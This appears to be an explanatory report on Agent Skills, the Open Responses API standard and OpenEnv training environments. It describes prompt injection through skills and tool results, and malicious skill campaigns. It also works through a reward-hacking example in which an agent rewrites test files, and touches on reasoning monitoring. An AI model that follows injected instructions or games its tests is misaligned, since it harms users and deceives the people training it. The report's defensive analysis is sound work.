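*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that coding agents also recommend skills whose names they have invented. Letting the agent look up information, revise its answer or compare answers with other models did not eliminate the problem. One model with more recent training data recommended nothing for 56.8% of prompts, but the names it did give were still unreliable. These errors are a security risk because an attacker could publish a harmful skill under a name that agents tend to invent.

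### Instructions and code from a stranger

A skill's author can affect a user's computer through the text that the model follows and the scripts that the agent runs. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It often arrives in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads while working. A harness can instruct the model to treat such material as information and ignore any instructions in it, although models do not always comply. That rule cannot work for skills, because people install them so that the model will follow their instructions. If a stranger's copy of `fix-failing-test` contained a step that sent project files to an outside address, the model might flag the step as dangerous or treat it as part of the team's procedure.

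Once a script starts, what it does no longer depends on the model's judgement. It has whatever access the harness gives to commands, which on an ordinary laptop may include personal files, saved passwords and the internet. Because a script can run without being loaded into the context window, the model may run code it has never read.

The format also makes a trial run less informative. An author can put a harmful instruction in a reference file that the agent opens only in certain cases, so the skill may work well for weeks before the instruction takes effect. An unopened skill may also pose some risk. The skills that Tank and Nama tested were well meant, but if their descriptions alone could change an agent's answers, a hostile description might too.

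### What surveys and marketplaces have found

The first large survey dates from December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 entries from two marketplaces and kept 31,132 distinct skills, with 3,574 scripts. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the survey found at least one of 14 kinds of vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, or about 8,100. Skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability.

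A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Careless authors can create one by accident, so the 26.1% is not the share of malicious skills. The survey may also have missed some of the worst cases because marketplaces or users had already removed them. *SkillProbe* describes a follow-up study that checked the behavior of 98,380 skills for signs of malice. The study confirmed two types of attacker, those who steal data and those who take control of the agent.

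The best-documented case on a public marketplace is ClawHavoc, a campaign that targeted ClawHub, the registry of skills for the agent program OpenClaw. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the network company Cisco reported in March 2026 that the campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. *SKILLLITE* lists stolen passwords and data, malware, and remote access to users' machines as consequences of such incidents.

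If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub's registry in March, the registry held about 4,000 skills. By August 20, when Cheng and colleagues copied its records, it held 76,780. The same 800 skills would have been about 1% of that total, so the March percentage is a poor guide to the risk of choosing a skill there now.

Marketplaces responded to reports of malicious skills by scanning skills automatically. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. It concludes that either malicious skills or false alarms are very common. The marketplaces offer different skills, but the nearly eightfold difference between the highest and lowest rates suggests that their scanners also apply different standards.

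False alarms matter most when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 59 skills, about 50 of them harmless. Users who keep seeing false warnings may start to ignore the correct ones too.

### Defences inside and outside the format

The Agent Skills format itself does very little to protect users. Their protection depends mostly on the products that run skills, the marketplaces that distribute them and the people who install them.

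| Defence | What the format provides | What others must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Instructions in readable text | A person to read the instructions and scripts |
| Signing | No field for a signature | A way to sign skills and check signatures |
| Scanning | A checker for the frontmatter only | Scanners for harmful text and code |
| Permission limits | allowed-tools, which can only waive a request for approval | Rules on what the agent may do, and approval prompts |
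| Sandboxes | Nothing | An isolated place to run scripts |

The allowed-tools field could give users a false sense of safety, because the skill's author fills it in. When a skill comes from a stranger, it is safer for the agent to ignore the field and ask the user for approval each time.

Reviewing a single skill is practical. Li and colleagues found that the median published skill, with all its files, is about 1,800 tokens, or a few pages. Brainlabs, a marketing agency, has a person check every skill its staff submit. Doing the same for a public marketplace would be much harder. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million public skills, twice Anthropic's figure, though they counted a skill more than once if it appeared in more than one source.

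A digital signature shows who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. This would protect the pricing team against someone tampering with a colleague's file. But an attacker can sign a harmful skill too, so a signature is useful only if the user has reason to trust the signer.

Scanning works on a larger scale, but a scanner that examines one skill at a time can miss dangers that arise only when an agent uses several together. *SkillProbe* notes that both the December survey and its follow-up left out such combinations. It proposes checking each skill for dangerous combinations with other skills, and for mismatches between its description and its behavior, before a marketplace accepts it.

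Permission limits and sandboxes can reduce the damage from a skill that passes every check. If the pricing team runs `run_related.py` in a sandbox that holds only the project's code and has no internet access, a malicious version of the script cannot read the programmer's saved passwords or send the code elsewhere. It could still damage the copy of the project inside the sandbox, and the skill's text could lead the model to make a bad repair, so the team would have to read the changes before accepting them.

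## Open Responses: one request format for many model providers

The pricing team can copy its skill folder from one company's agent to another's. The code that sends requests to a model is harder to move, because each provider has its own format. Jones's example is a request to explain why a test is failing, with the reply limited to 512 tokens.

| Part of the request | Anthropic's Messages API | Google's generateContent API | Open Responses |
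|---|---|---|---|
| Model | `model` | Part of the web address | `model` |
| Question | `content`, inside `messages` | `text`, inside `parts`, inside `contents` | `input` |
| Limit on the reply | `max_tokens` | `maxOutputTokens`, inside `generationConfig` | `max_output_tokens` |

A programmer could write a translation for these three lines in a few minutes. But providers also use different formats for tool calls, images, error messages and replies that arrive piece by piece, and the team has to revise its translation whenever a provider changes one of them.

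### From Chat Completions to Responses

OpenAI's first interface of this kind, Completions, dates from 2020 and continued whatever text a developer sent. Chat Completions followed in 2023. It takes a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user or assistant, and returns the next message. OpenAI built it in a weekend, according to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025).

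The Chat Completions design suits conversations better than agents, which may write a sentence, call two tools and then write another sentence. It puts the text and the tool calls into one message, so a developer cannot tell which came first. Between requests, it also drops the model's reasoning, which is the working text that many recent models produce before they answer or act.

OpenAI's first interface for agents, the Assistants API, was never widely adopted, and OpenAI closed it on August 26, 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. OpenAI released the Responses API in March 2025, and its *New tools for building agents* said the API combined the simplicity of Chat Completions with the tool use of Assistants. The Responses API returns a list of separate items in the order the model produced them, and it can carry reasoning from one request to the next.

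Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAU-bench, a test in which agents use tools to help simulated customers, when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. It also reports a 40% to 80% improvement in cache use, meaning that OpenAI's servers more often reuse work already done on the same text. All these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The company still supports Chat Completions but recommends Responses for new projects.

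Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that OpenAI created the problem that the new interface solves. A developer who can see a model's reasoning can send it back with the rest of the history, even through Chat Completions. OpenAI keeps the reasoning secret, so it needed an interface that either stores the reasoning on its servers or returns it encrypted. Coffey and Mital partly confirm this, giving "competitive risks" as one reason for hiding the reasoning, along with the hallucinations and harmful content it may contain.

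Willison (2026) had hoped for a standard based on the widely copied Chat Completions. In *Open Responses*, he accepted the newer interface instead because OpenAI had designed it around features of recent models, including reasoning. A standard based on Chat Completions would probably have been easier to adopt in January 2026, but it would have needed new parts for agents almost immediately.

### Items, events and tools

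The basic unit of Open Responses' *Specification* is the item. Items include messages, requests to run one of the developer's tools (`function_call`), the results of those tools (`function_call_output`) and pieces of reasoning. Each item produced in a response has an identifier, a type and a status.

An item is `in_progress` while the model is writing it and `completed` once it is finished, after which the server may not change it. If the model runs out of tokens partway through, the item becomes `incomplete`, and it must be the last item in a response that is also incomplete. A harness can therefore tell a finished tool call from one cut off in the middle of, say, an e-mail address. The rules are not quite consistent, since one passage gives these three as the basic statuses, while another lists "failed" as a typical status and lets implementers add their own.

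A long reply takes time to write, so a server can stream it, which means sending it in pieces as the model produces them. In Open Responses each piece is an event with a name and a number. A short text answer produces roughly this sequence:

1. `response.output_item.added` announces a new message, which is still empty.
2. `response.content_part.added` opens a part of the message for text.
3. `response.output_text.delta` adds a few characters. This event repeats until the text is complete.
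4. `response.output_text.done` gives the full text, and two further events close the part and the message.
5. `response.completed` ends the response.

The numbers let a harness detect a missing event. Providers may add their own events, for example to report how long a step took, as long as a harness that ignores them can still assemble the whole response.

Whether a developer can stop a tool call depends on who runs the tool. If the developer runs it, the harness can refuse the call. If the provider runs it, as with OpenAI's file search, the server executes the call and the model continues without a pause. An MCP server is an intermediate case, because the tool runs on someone else's machine but the developer still does not get control before the call runs. For a provider's own tools, the specification recommends an item that records how the model called the tool, whether the call succeeded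 and what it returned, but the developer gets this record only after the tool has run.

A harness can avoid resending the full history by sending only the new items and a `previous_response_id`, which identifies an earlier response. The server then joins the earlier input, the earlier output and the new input, in that order. The request is shorter, but the model still has to process the full history, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens again.

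OpenAI's migration guide also warns that the top-level `instructions` field does not carry over this way. The Open Responses rules are less clear, because they say the server reloads "configuration relevant to the model's reasoning", which could include this field. A team that uses the field for a rule such as "never e-mail a customer without approval" should send it with every request.

When the joined history no longer fits in the context window, the server may cut older material if `truncation` is set to `auto`, but must return an error instead if it is set to `disabled`.

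Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) lists two versions, the January original and an April 24 update. The update added optional WebSocket connections, which stay open between harness and server across many requests. The server can keep the latest response in the connection's memory, so a customer who does not allow permanent storage can still continue a conversation by sending that response's identifier. If the connection closes or reaches its 60-minute limit, that copy is lost and the harness has to resend the history.

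The update also added a compaction request. The server returns a shortened history, which the harness uses to start a new chain of responses. An optional `phase` label now distinguishes a model's intermediate comments from its final answer.

### From the sales report to the e-mail

In an example in the specification, a user asks for a summary of the latest sales data and then a draft of a follow-up e-mail. The request describes two functions that the developer would run. `get_latest_sales_report` requires a region, and `send_email` requires a recipient, a subject and a body. The request's list of allowed tools includes only `get_latest_sales_report`.

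The model needs the figures before it can write anything. The user has not named a region, so the model must ask for one or choose one. Suppose it chooses Europe. The server returns the first item below, then the harness runs the function and sends back the second.

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "id": "fc_01",
  "status": "completed",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "get_latest_sales_report",
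  "arguments": "{\"region\": \"Europe\"}"
}

{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "output": "Third-quarter sales in Europe rose by 4%."
}
```

The shared `call_id` links the result to the call, which matters when a model has called several tools at once. The model now has the report in its context and writes an ordinary message containing the summary and the text of the e-mail. This ends the loop, and the e-mail remains a draft, as the user wanted.

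The model might try to call `send_email` anyway. For example, the report could contain a sentence telling the reader to forward the figures to an outside address, and the model could mistake that for an instruction. The server must then reject or suppress the call. A provider may also train its model to respect the list of allowed tools, but it must enforce the list whether or not the training works.

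The request includes `send_email` before the model is allowed to call it so that the provider can use its cache. A provider can reuse its earlier work on the beginning of a prompt only if that beginning has not changed, and removing a tool's description changes it. `allowed_tools` lets the harness change permissions between requests while keeping the descriptions the same. Once a manager has approved the draft, the harness can send the same two descriptions and allow both functions.

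The restriction applies to the names of tools, not their effects. If the list included a tool for running any command on a computer, the model could perhaps use it to send the e-mail. The restriction also depends on the server. Vercel's *OpenResponses API with AI Gateway* gives four options for controlling tools, none of which is a list of allowed tools: let the model decide, require a call, forbid all calls, or name one specific function. Confusion about where the list belongs could contribute to such gaps, because the specification's text describes `allowed_tools` as a separate field, but its example puts the list inside the `tool_choice` field.

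Developers should therefore check permissions in the harness as well. This is easy for `send_email`, because the harness runs it. If the provider ran the tool instead, the message could be sent before the harness could block it.

### What a reasoning item reveals

If the team learns that the model did try to send the e-mail, they may want to know why. The function call records the recipient and the text but not the reason. A reasoning item may contain the reason, depending on which of its three fields the provider fills in.

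| Field | Content | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | The raw text of the reasoning | Readable in full, unless the provider has shortened it |
| `encrypted_content` | The reasoning in a protected form that the harness can only store and send back | None without the provider's help |
| `summary` | A short account of the main steps | Readable, but details may be missing |

All three fields are optional, so a server could follow the specification and still give the team an empty reasoning item.

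The raw text would be the most helpful, as it might show that the model mistook a sentence in the report for an instruction from the user. The encrypted field lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning, but a company that archives it for later audits will need the provider to decode it. A summary can be read immediately, but the specification recommends summaries both as safe to show to end users and as an aid to debugging, and these two purposes can conflict. For example, a provider might leave the suspicious sentence out of a summary meant for the public.

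OpenAI's case for secrecy rests partly on safety. Coffey and Mital quote Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who argued that a model's hidden reasoning could let OpenAI watch for signs of manipulation. For this to work, the company must not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it does not want to show users reasoning that it has left untrained. Pachocki made his argument conditional on the reasoning being "faithful and legible". That is a demanding condition, because a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its action. The argument also leaves inspection to OpenAI, so an outside investigator, or a customer with a misdirected e-mail, gets only what the company chooses to return.

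The record of the model's actions is more dependable than the record of its reasons. The items show, in order, that the model asked for the European report, what it received and what it wrote next. But the record of actions can also have a gap, because the rules allow a server to turn a forbidden tool call into an ordinary reply. The attempt to send the e-mail might then never appear in the output. A team that wants to know about such attempts could allow the call at the server and block it in the harness, where the team can log it.

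### Moving a half-finished conversation

The specification's rules let us work out what would happen if the team changed providers in the middle of this task. Suppose provider A's model has read the sales report and used A's own web search to look up news about the customer, but has not yet written the e-mail. A's service then becomes slow, and the team wants to finish with provider B, which also accepts Open Responses.

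| Part of the conversation | What happens at provider B |
|---|---|
| Text messages from the user and the model | B can use them |
| The report function, its call and its result | B can normally use them |
| The record of A's web search | B may ignore it or fail to understand it |
| Encrypted reasoning from A | B cannot read it |
| A's raw reasoning or summary, if A returned one | The team can read it and pass it on as ordinary text |
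| The identifier of A's stored response | B has no response with that identifier |

The web search is a problem because it belongs to provider A. A provider can define its own item types but must prefix them with its name, as in `openai:web_search_call`. The specification advises developers to treat any conversation containing such an item as specific to that provider. The harness can often preserve the content by copying the search results into an ordinary message, if A returned them in readable form.

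Relying on stored responses is riskier. A harness that has sent only identifiers and new items, without keeping its own copy, has no history to give to B. It might still be able to fetch the history from A, but not if A's service has failed altogether. B may not accept identifiers in the first place. Databricks' *Query a model with the Open Responses API* tells developers to send the full conversation on every turn, because the service does not support `previous_response_id`. EmbeddedLLM's *API Reference* describes a gateway that does support it. (A gateway is a service that passes requests on to models, as the foundation's own Agent Router does.)

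Even a standard function call can lead to a rejected request. When Gemini calls a function through Databricks, the item includes an encrypted value that the harness must return unchanged with the function's result. The server rejects the request if the value is missing. Databricks warns that some agent frameworks drop the value when they rebuild the call from its name, arguments and `call_id`. A call made by another company's model would also lack this value, so a team that switches to Gemini midway might have to rewrite the earlier call and its result as plain text.

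A careful harness can thus move nearly everything except the hidden reasoning. B's model will receive the sales figures and the customer news, but not the conclusions A's model drew from them. The Responses API was designed to keep that reasoning, and Coffey and Mital attribute the 5% gain on TAU-bench to keeping it. Open Responses can preserve this benefit while a conversation stays with one provider. If the team switches once, the loss is probably small, because B's model can reason about the material again. A system that changes providers at every step would lose the reasoning each time.

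### The same request, treated differently

A provider can also accept a request in full but apply its settings differently depending on the model. Temperature, for instance, controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Databricks accepts values from 0 to 2 but describes Claude and Gemini as using a scale from 0 to 1, so it halves the value before passing it to them, turning 1.0 into 0.5.

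Other settings have no effect. With models from companies other than OpenAI, Databricks accepts the `truncation` field and repeats it in the reply but does not act on it. A developer who chose `disabled` to stop the server from silently dropping part of the history would see the setting confirmed but could not rely on it.

The features available can depend on the model behind the service. On Databricks, Gemini accepts a link to a picture, whereas Claude needs the picture's data inside the request. Claude also cannot stream a reply or use its reasoning while following a fixed output structure there. Only some of the open models that Databricks hosts accept images, and a request for an unsupported feature returns an error.

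A common format doesn't make different models behave the same way. B's model might choose another region, request the report twice or write a worse e-mail, so the pricing team would need to rerun its own tests after changing models, just as it would after changing a skill.

### Who uses the format, and how they test it

The project's homepage, Open Responses, lists twelve backers, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Nvidia, Databricks, Red Hat, Vercel, Hugging Face and the makers of popular software for running open models, such as Ollama and vLLM. It does not list Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

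Willison found the list of launch partners notable. One of them, OpenRouter, gives developers access to models from many companies, and he expected it alone to make the format usable with almost every existing model.

The services' own documentation is better evidence of a working product than a company's name on the homepage, which shows only support. Databricks and Vercel document working endpoints, and Vercel's examples use Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra as a fallback. EmbeddedLLM's gateway implements the format for models that run on vLLM.

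Mozilla.ai has added the format to a library for calling models. The library's *Responses* page warns that not all providers support this kind of request. It also describes one type of result for providers that comply with Open Responses and another for OpenAI's native API, so some programs need to handle OpenAI, the company behind the design, separately. OGX, an open-source project that reproduces the Responses API, lists preserving reasoning content as not yet implemented.

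Anthropic and Google keep their own interfaces, the Messages API and the Gemini API. Databricks' *Query foundation and embedding models* recommends these native interfaces for access to a provider's latest features. For OpenAI's models, Databricks also recommends OpenAI's original Responses API, because it supports more settings and tools. For Claude and Gemini, intermediaries currently add Open Responses as a layer on top of the native interfaces. Developers who use it can switch providers more easily but may have to wait for new features.

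Anyone can run Open Responses' 17 *Acceptance Tests* on a server. They mainly check that its replies have the required fields and the right structure. Ten of the tests can run in a web browser and cover, among other things, basic text, streaming, a function call, an image, a multi-turn conversation and compaction. The other seven run from the command line and test WebSocket connections, which servers do not have to offer.

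None of the 17 tests is named for `allowed_tools`, the rule that should stop the model from sending the e-mail, so a server could apparently ignore it and still pass them all. The multi-turn conversation test sends the earlier messages in full, so it would not reveal that an ordinary connection lacks `previous_response_id`.

Strictly speaking, the Databricks service doesn't meet the specification's definition of compliance, even though Jones presents it as an existing implementation. An API is compliant if it implements the specification directly or adds to it, and the specification requires a server to load the earlier response when it receives an identifier. Databricks describes its service as having "a focused feature set" and leaves out stored responses. A harness that always sends the whole history is unaffected, but a developer should read a provider's list of exceptions before relying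 on a claim of compatibility.

Willison noted in January that developers of client libraries had no test suite to show whether their software handles every reply correctly. The published tests still check only servers. A client suite could catch mistakes like the missing Gemini value, although the project would first have to decide whether to standardise that field.

### A standard modelled on one company's API

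Basing a common standard on OpenAI's product gives OpenAI an advantage. Code written for its models already roughly fits the standard, while Anthropic and Google must change their interfaces, maintain a second one or leave translation to others. Open Responses also remains closely tied to OpenAI. Its *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted the day before the foundation announced the donation, defines the project's mission as a specification "built on the OpenAI Responses API". The April edition of the machine-readable specification (Open Responses, 2026) lists OpenAI's address as the server. Steve Coffey, who co-wrote OpenAI's explanation of the Responses API, spoke for Open Responses in the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement.

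New features may also enter the standard through OpenAI's products. InfoQ's *OpenAI Extends the Responses API to Serve as a Foundation* (2026) described compaction as part of OpenAI's API in March, and Open Responses added it in April. If this pattern continues, OpenAI's customers will get new functions first, and its competitors will have to fit their models to a design they did not choose. However, compaction is only one case, and not every OpenAI feature becomes part of the shared standard. The specification treats OpenAI's web search as a provider's extension, with OpenAI's name in front, as it would treat a search tool from Google.

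The reply to the objection is that a familiar design is easier to adopt. For example, Python code in Vercel's documentation uses OpenAI's client library but changes the address and key to send the request to Claude. Developers who know that library have almost nothing to learn. A new design that favoured nobody would have been unusable until volunteers wrote libraries for it. Familiarity can also work against OpenAI, because a company that built its agent on the Responses API can now try a competitor's model without rewriting much.

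This reply is convincing for text and function calls, where providers differ mostly in how they name and arrange the fields. It is less convincing for reasoning, where the format accommodates a business decision to keep the raw text secret. Competitors can fill in the `content` field, but they cannot make OpenAI do so. The standard's steering committee, which initially consists of the project's maintainers, could do so only by making the field compulsory, and every provider may now leave it empty.

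## OpenEnv: a common interface to training environments

OpenEnv, unlike Agent Skills and Open Responses, is for developers who want to change a model's weights through reinforcement learning. It standardises the connection between the training system and the environment, which presents the tasks and scores the attempts. Suppose the pricing team wants to train an open model to repair discount functions. Without a standard, if the team writes its environment for one training system, a colleague who prefers another has to rewrite the parts that connect the environment to the new system.

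### Reset, step and state

An OpenEnv environment responds to three main calls. `reset()` starts an episode and returns what the agent may see at the beginning. `step()` carries out one action from the agent and returns the result. `state()` returns details such as the episode's identifier and the number of steps so far. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a fourth call, `close()`, which shuts down connections and containers.

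The observation is what the agent can see after a step. According to OpenEnv's *Concepts*, it comes with the reward, the end-of-episode flag and any metadata. In a Wordle environment, for example, the action is a five-letter guess, and the observation marks each letter as correct, misplaced or absent. The episode ends when the agent finds the word or has used six guesses. The environment stores the hidden word but leaves it out of the observation, because the agent would have nothing to learn if it could see the answer.

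OpenEnv credits this design to Gymnasium, a library that researchers have long used to train agents on games and simulated machines. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example of a pole balanced on a cart. The agent reads four numbers, pushes the cart left or right, and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. With a language model, the action is more likely to be code or a tool call, and the observation is the text that comes back. Each environment defines its own kinds of action and observation, but the calls stay the same, so a training system that can run Wordle can also run the pricing team's repairs without new connecting code.

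### A server, a client and a package

The environment runs as a server, and the training system reaches it through a small client program. The client and server usually keep a WebSocket connection open so the server can track an episode from one step to the next. Because the two programs are separate, training can use expensive graphics processors while most environments run well on ordinary processors, and the programs can use conflicting versions of the same library.

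An author distributes an environment as a folder. It holds the code for the client and the server, the definitions of actions and observations, and a recipe for building a Docker container, which bundles a program with the software it needs. A manifest named `openenv.yaml` lists the main parts. The pricing team's could look like this:

```yaml
name: repair_env
version: 0.1.0
description: Broken pricing functions for an agent to repair
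client:
  class_name: RepairClient
  module: repair_env.client
action:
  class_name: RepairAction
  module: repair_env.models
observation:
  class_name: RepairObservation
  module: repair_env.models
default_image: repair-env:latest
spec_version: 1
```

OpenEnv's command-line program creates such a folder, checks it and uploads it to Hugging Face Spaces. According to OpenEnv's *Core API*, a server handles one session at a time unless its author declares that it can safely handle several. Two sessions that write to the same file could spoil each other's results.

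### MCP tools in training and in live use

Some environments, such as Calendar Gym, offer their tools through MCP. Turing, a company that sells training environments, built Calendar Gym to test scheduling agents. It has more than 25 tools for jobs such as listing calendars, creating events and changing permissions.

During training, the agent's tool call goes through `step()` as part of an action, so the environment can attach a reward to the result. In live use, an agent can call the same tools directly through MCP, with no episode or reward. The agent therefore trains with the tool names and inputs it will use later. Calendar Gym also gives each session its own database, which a developer can restore between runs, but a real calendar has no equivalent reset if an agent invites the wrong people.

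Only some environments work this way. According to the maintainers' article for the Agentic AI Foundation, in the version current in mid-October 2026, Wordle still used its own action type, while FinQA, an environment for financial questions, used MCP.

### Environments, datasets, benchmarks and sandboxes

Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), the post that launched OpenEnv, described environments as "sandboxes", which may be partly why people later confused OpenEnv with OpenSandbox. People also confuse environments with datasets and benchmarks.

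| Term | The pricing team's version |
|---|---|
| Dataset | A stored collection of broken functions with their tests |
| Environment | The program that presents a function, runs each repair and returns a reward |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of functions with fixed scoring rules, for comparing different agents |
| Sandbox | The isolated place where the repaired code runs |

One project can contain all four. OpenEnv's catalogue, *Environments*, includes a wrapper for Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line test. The tasks form a dataset, the scoring rules make it a benchmark, and the wrapper turns the benchmark into an environment that can run the tasks in Docker.

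A task for an agent usually includes more than would fit in one row of a table. Kolavi and colleagues describe SETA, a collection of 1,376 command-line tasks. Each comes with a prompt, the files the agent will work on, a test program and a file of weights for converting test results into a reward. OpenEnv leaves developers to supply such tasks.

### One episode, with numbers

OpenEnv's *Rubrics* explains how an author can build a reward from smaller checks. Its example for code gives 70% of the weight to tests and 30% to style. It also has a gate, a condition that sets the whole reward to zero if the code does not compile. For code that does compile:

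reward = 0.7 × (tests passed ÷ total tests) + 0.3 × style

Suppose the pricing team adopts this formula, writes ten tests for each function and lets the agent submit two repairs per episode. An episode could go as follows.

| Call | What comes back | Reward | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reset()` | The broken function and the task | None yet | No |
| `step()` with a first repair | A syntax error in line 4 | 0 | No |
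| `step()` with a second repair | 8 of 10 tests passed, style 0.5 | 0.71 | Yes |

The last reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.56 + 0.15. Without the gate, the first repair would have earned 0.15 for its style even though it could not run.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, would score this episode at 0.71, because the recommended connection stores the most recent reward. An author can also hold back the score until the end and then divide it among the steps. One ready-made rubric multiplies the final score by a discount factor once for each step before the last. With a factor of 0.9, the second repair would get 0.71 and the first about 0.64. The rationale is that early steps deserve some credit for the outcome, though 0.64 is rather generous for the first repair in this episode, which was a syntax error.

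For qualities too subjective for a formula, OpenEnv lets another language model act as judge and score, for example, the clarity of an explanation from 0 to 10. Each judgment costs money, and the same work may get a different score if judged again, so the documentation recommends running cheaper checks first and using the judge only on work that passes them.

### A higher reward for worse work

The agent in this episode has two failing tests left. If it can write to the test files, it could change the expected values so that all ten pass. The reward would then rise to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, even though the function would be no better and the tests would no longer catch its errors.

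This is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that does not accomplish what the designer wanted. Once it has happened, training makes it more common. OpenEnv's tutorials use GRPO, a method that has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If three honest repairs earn 0.71 each and one attempt that edits the tests earns 0.85, the average is 0.745. The attempt that edits the tests is 0.105 above the average, and each honest repair is 0.035 below it. The next update therefore makes editing the tests more likely and honest repair less likely, and the resulting rise in average reward would look like an improvement.

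A shared interface cannot prevent this because it delivers a reward of 0.85 the same way however the agent earned it. The gate doesn't help, since the code compiles. OpenEnv can record each check separately, but the test score would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, just as it would after a proper repair. The environment's author has to keep the tests somewhere the agent cannot write to, or replace them with clean copies before scoring. Either precaution would bring the reward back to 0.71.

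The project has a rule that agents cannot call `reset()`, according to an automated review of a proposal by Burtenshaw (2026). An agent therefore cannot erase a bad attempt and start again, but the rule does not protect the test files.

Agents can also collect undeserved rewards without touching any files. In the Pelican SVG environment, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had to write code for a picture of a pelican and a bicycle. Its structural score rose because the checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes, but it never learned to draw the bird, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026). The experimenters added a judge that looked at the picture, but this did not solve the problem, apparently because the judge's scores gave such a weak model too little to learn from.

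The reward function printed in Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) has a similar flaw. It gives 1 point for a successful tool call, adds 0.2 if the agent has taken fewer than five steps, and subtracts 0.1 for creating a new event, to discourage unnecessary ones. An agent can therefore earn 1.2 for listing the calendars but only 1.1 for creating the meeting the user asked for. Turing also checks the calendar database after a task, which would expose an agent that had only looked things up. But the sample check tests whether Alice can edit Bob's project calendar, so it also passes if the agent has made Alice the calendar's owner or given the whole company access.

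OpenEnv's sample style check lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 if the code contains two blank lines in a row, which Python's official style guide recommends between functions. An agent that follows the guide therefore loses 0.12 from its total reward. This is harmless in a tutorial, but it shows how easily a plausible check can reward the wrong thing.

Some errors come from the software used to compute the reward. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that the model received a zero whenever the program that rendered a picture timed out. If four equally good attempts were each worth 0.71, one timeout would lower the group's average to about 0.53, and training would then reinforce the other three only because their pictures had rendered in time. Paniego changed the reward for timeouts from zero to "none" and left those attempts out of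 the comparison.

Kolavi and colleagues call automatic checks such as unit tests "hard to game" and consider language-model judges riskier, because a model can learn to write what the judge overrates. That is probably right when the agent can't reach the checks, but a strict test that the agent can rewrite is easier to fool than a mediocre judge that it can't influence. In the pricing team's environment, the agent could reach the checks.

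### Who should define the reward

OpenEnv's publications differ on whether it should handle rewards. In December 2025, the GitHub contributor Darktex (2025) proposed the rubric system, which gives one final number for training alongside the separate scores. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), published on June 8, described OpenEnv as a way of connecting environments and "not a reward framework", and left reward definitions and scoring rubrics to the libraries that specialise in them. But the August documentation describes rewards as "computed inside the environment, not by external code".

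The conflict is smaller in practice than it looks, because rubrics are optional. An author can calculate the reward another way or connect a library that does so. The June post also described external rewards as future work, to be set out in RFC 007 (a "request for comments", or draft proposal open to discussion).

The numbering of these proposals then became confused. Burtenshaw titled a draft about datasets of tasks RFC 007, but its description calls it RFC 006. Three other drafts also claimed the number 006, including one about rewards with several components. In July the project page listed only RFCs 001 to 005. Version 0.10.0 came out on October 22, the day the foundation announced the project. In their article that day, the maintainers still described each environment as defining "its own behavior and scoring", so for now the person who writes an environment normally decides what counts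 as good work in it.

Keeping the task and its scoring together means two laboratories that download the same environment get the same reward for the same repair. Hidden answers can also stay on the server. But laboratories may reasonably want to score repairs differently. A team that cares little about style might prefer weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which would give the second repair 0.77 instead of 0.71. Darktex's proposal includes a way to change the weights during training, for example to phase out a bonus that is useful only at the start.

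It would probably be most sensible for the environment to take the measurements and for each laboratory to weight them. The environment would report that the code compiled, passed eight tests and scored 0.5 for style, and each laboratory would apply its own formula. Laboratories could still compare results because the measurements would be the same. This would not prevent reward hacking, because if an altered test file reports "10 of 10 tests passed", the reward will be wrong whatever weights the laboratory uses.

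### From two companies to a committee

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on October 23, 2025, with a draft specification and a hub where developers could share environments. Meta planned to connect the hub to TorchForge, a training library it was building.

In June 2026 coordination passed to a committee of Hugging Face, Meta's PyTorch group, Nvidia, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Prime Intellect, Mercor and Fleet AI. The official code moved to Hugging Face's GitHub account. Ten days later Microsoft (2026) announced that it had joined the OpenEnv community, and by August the documentation also listed Microsoft and RadixArk as committee members. Several members have a commercial interest in the standard. Modal, for instance, rents out sandboxes, and Prime Intellect makes a rival environment library.

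Hugging Face formally contributed OpenEnv, and the foundation's Technical Committee approved it on October 6. The code has since moved again, to an account in the project's own name. According to PyTorchKR, four of the nine maintainers who signed the October article work at Reflection, three at Hugging Face, one at Meta and one at Microsoft.

### How much people use it

The most informative evaluation on an OpenEnv environment is Turing's calendar study from February 2026. Agents succeeded in 89% of attempts when the task gave a calendar's exact identifier, but in 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary words, such as "Bob's project calendar". Some agents took the first calendar that seemed to match, and some invented identifiers.

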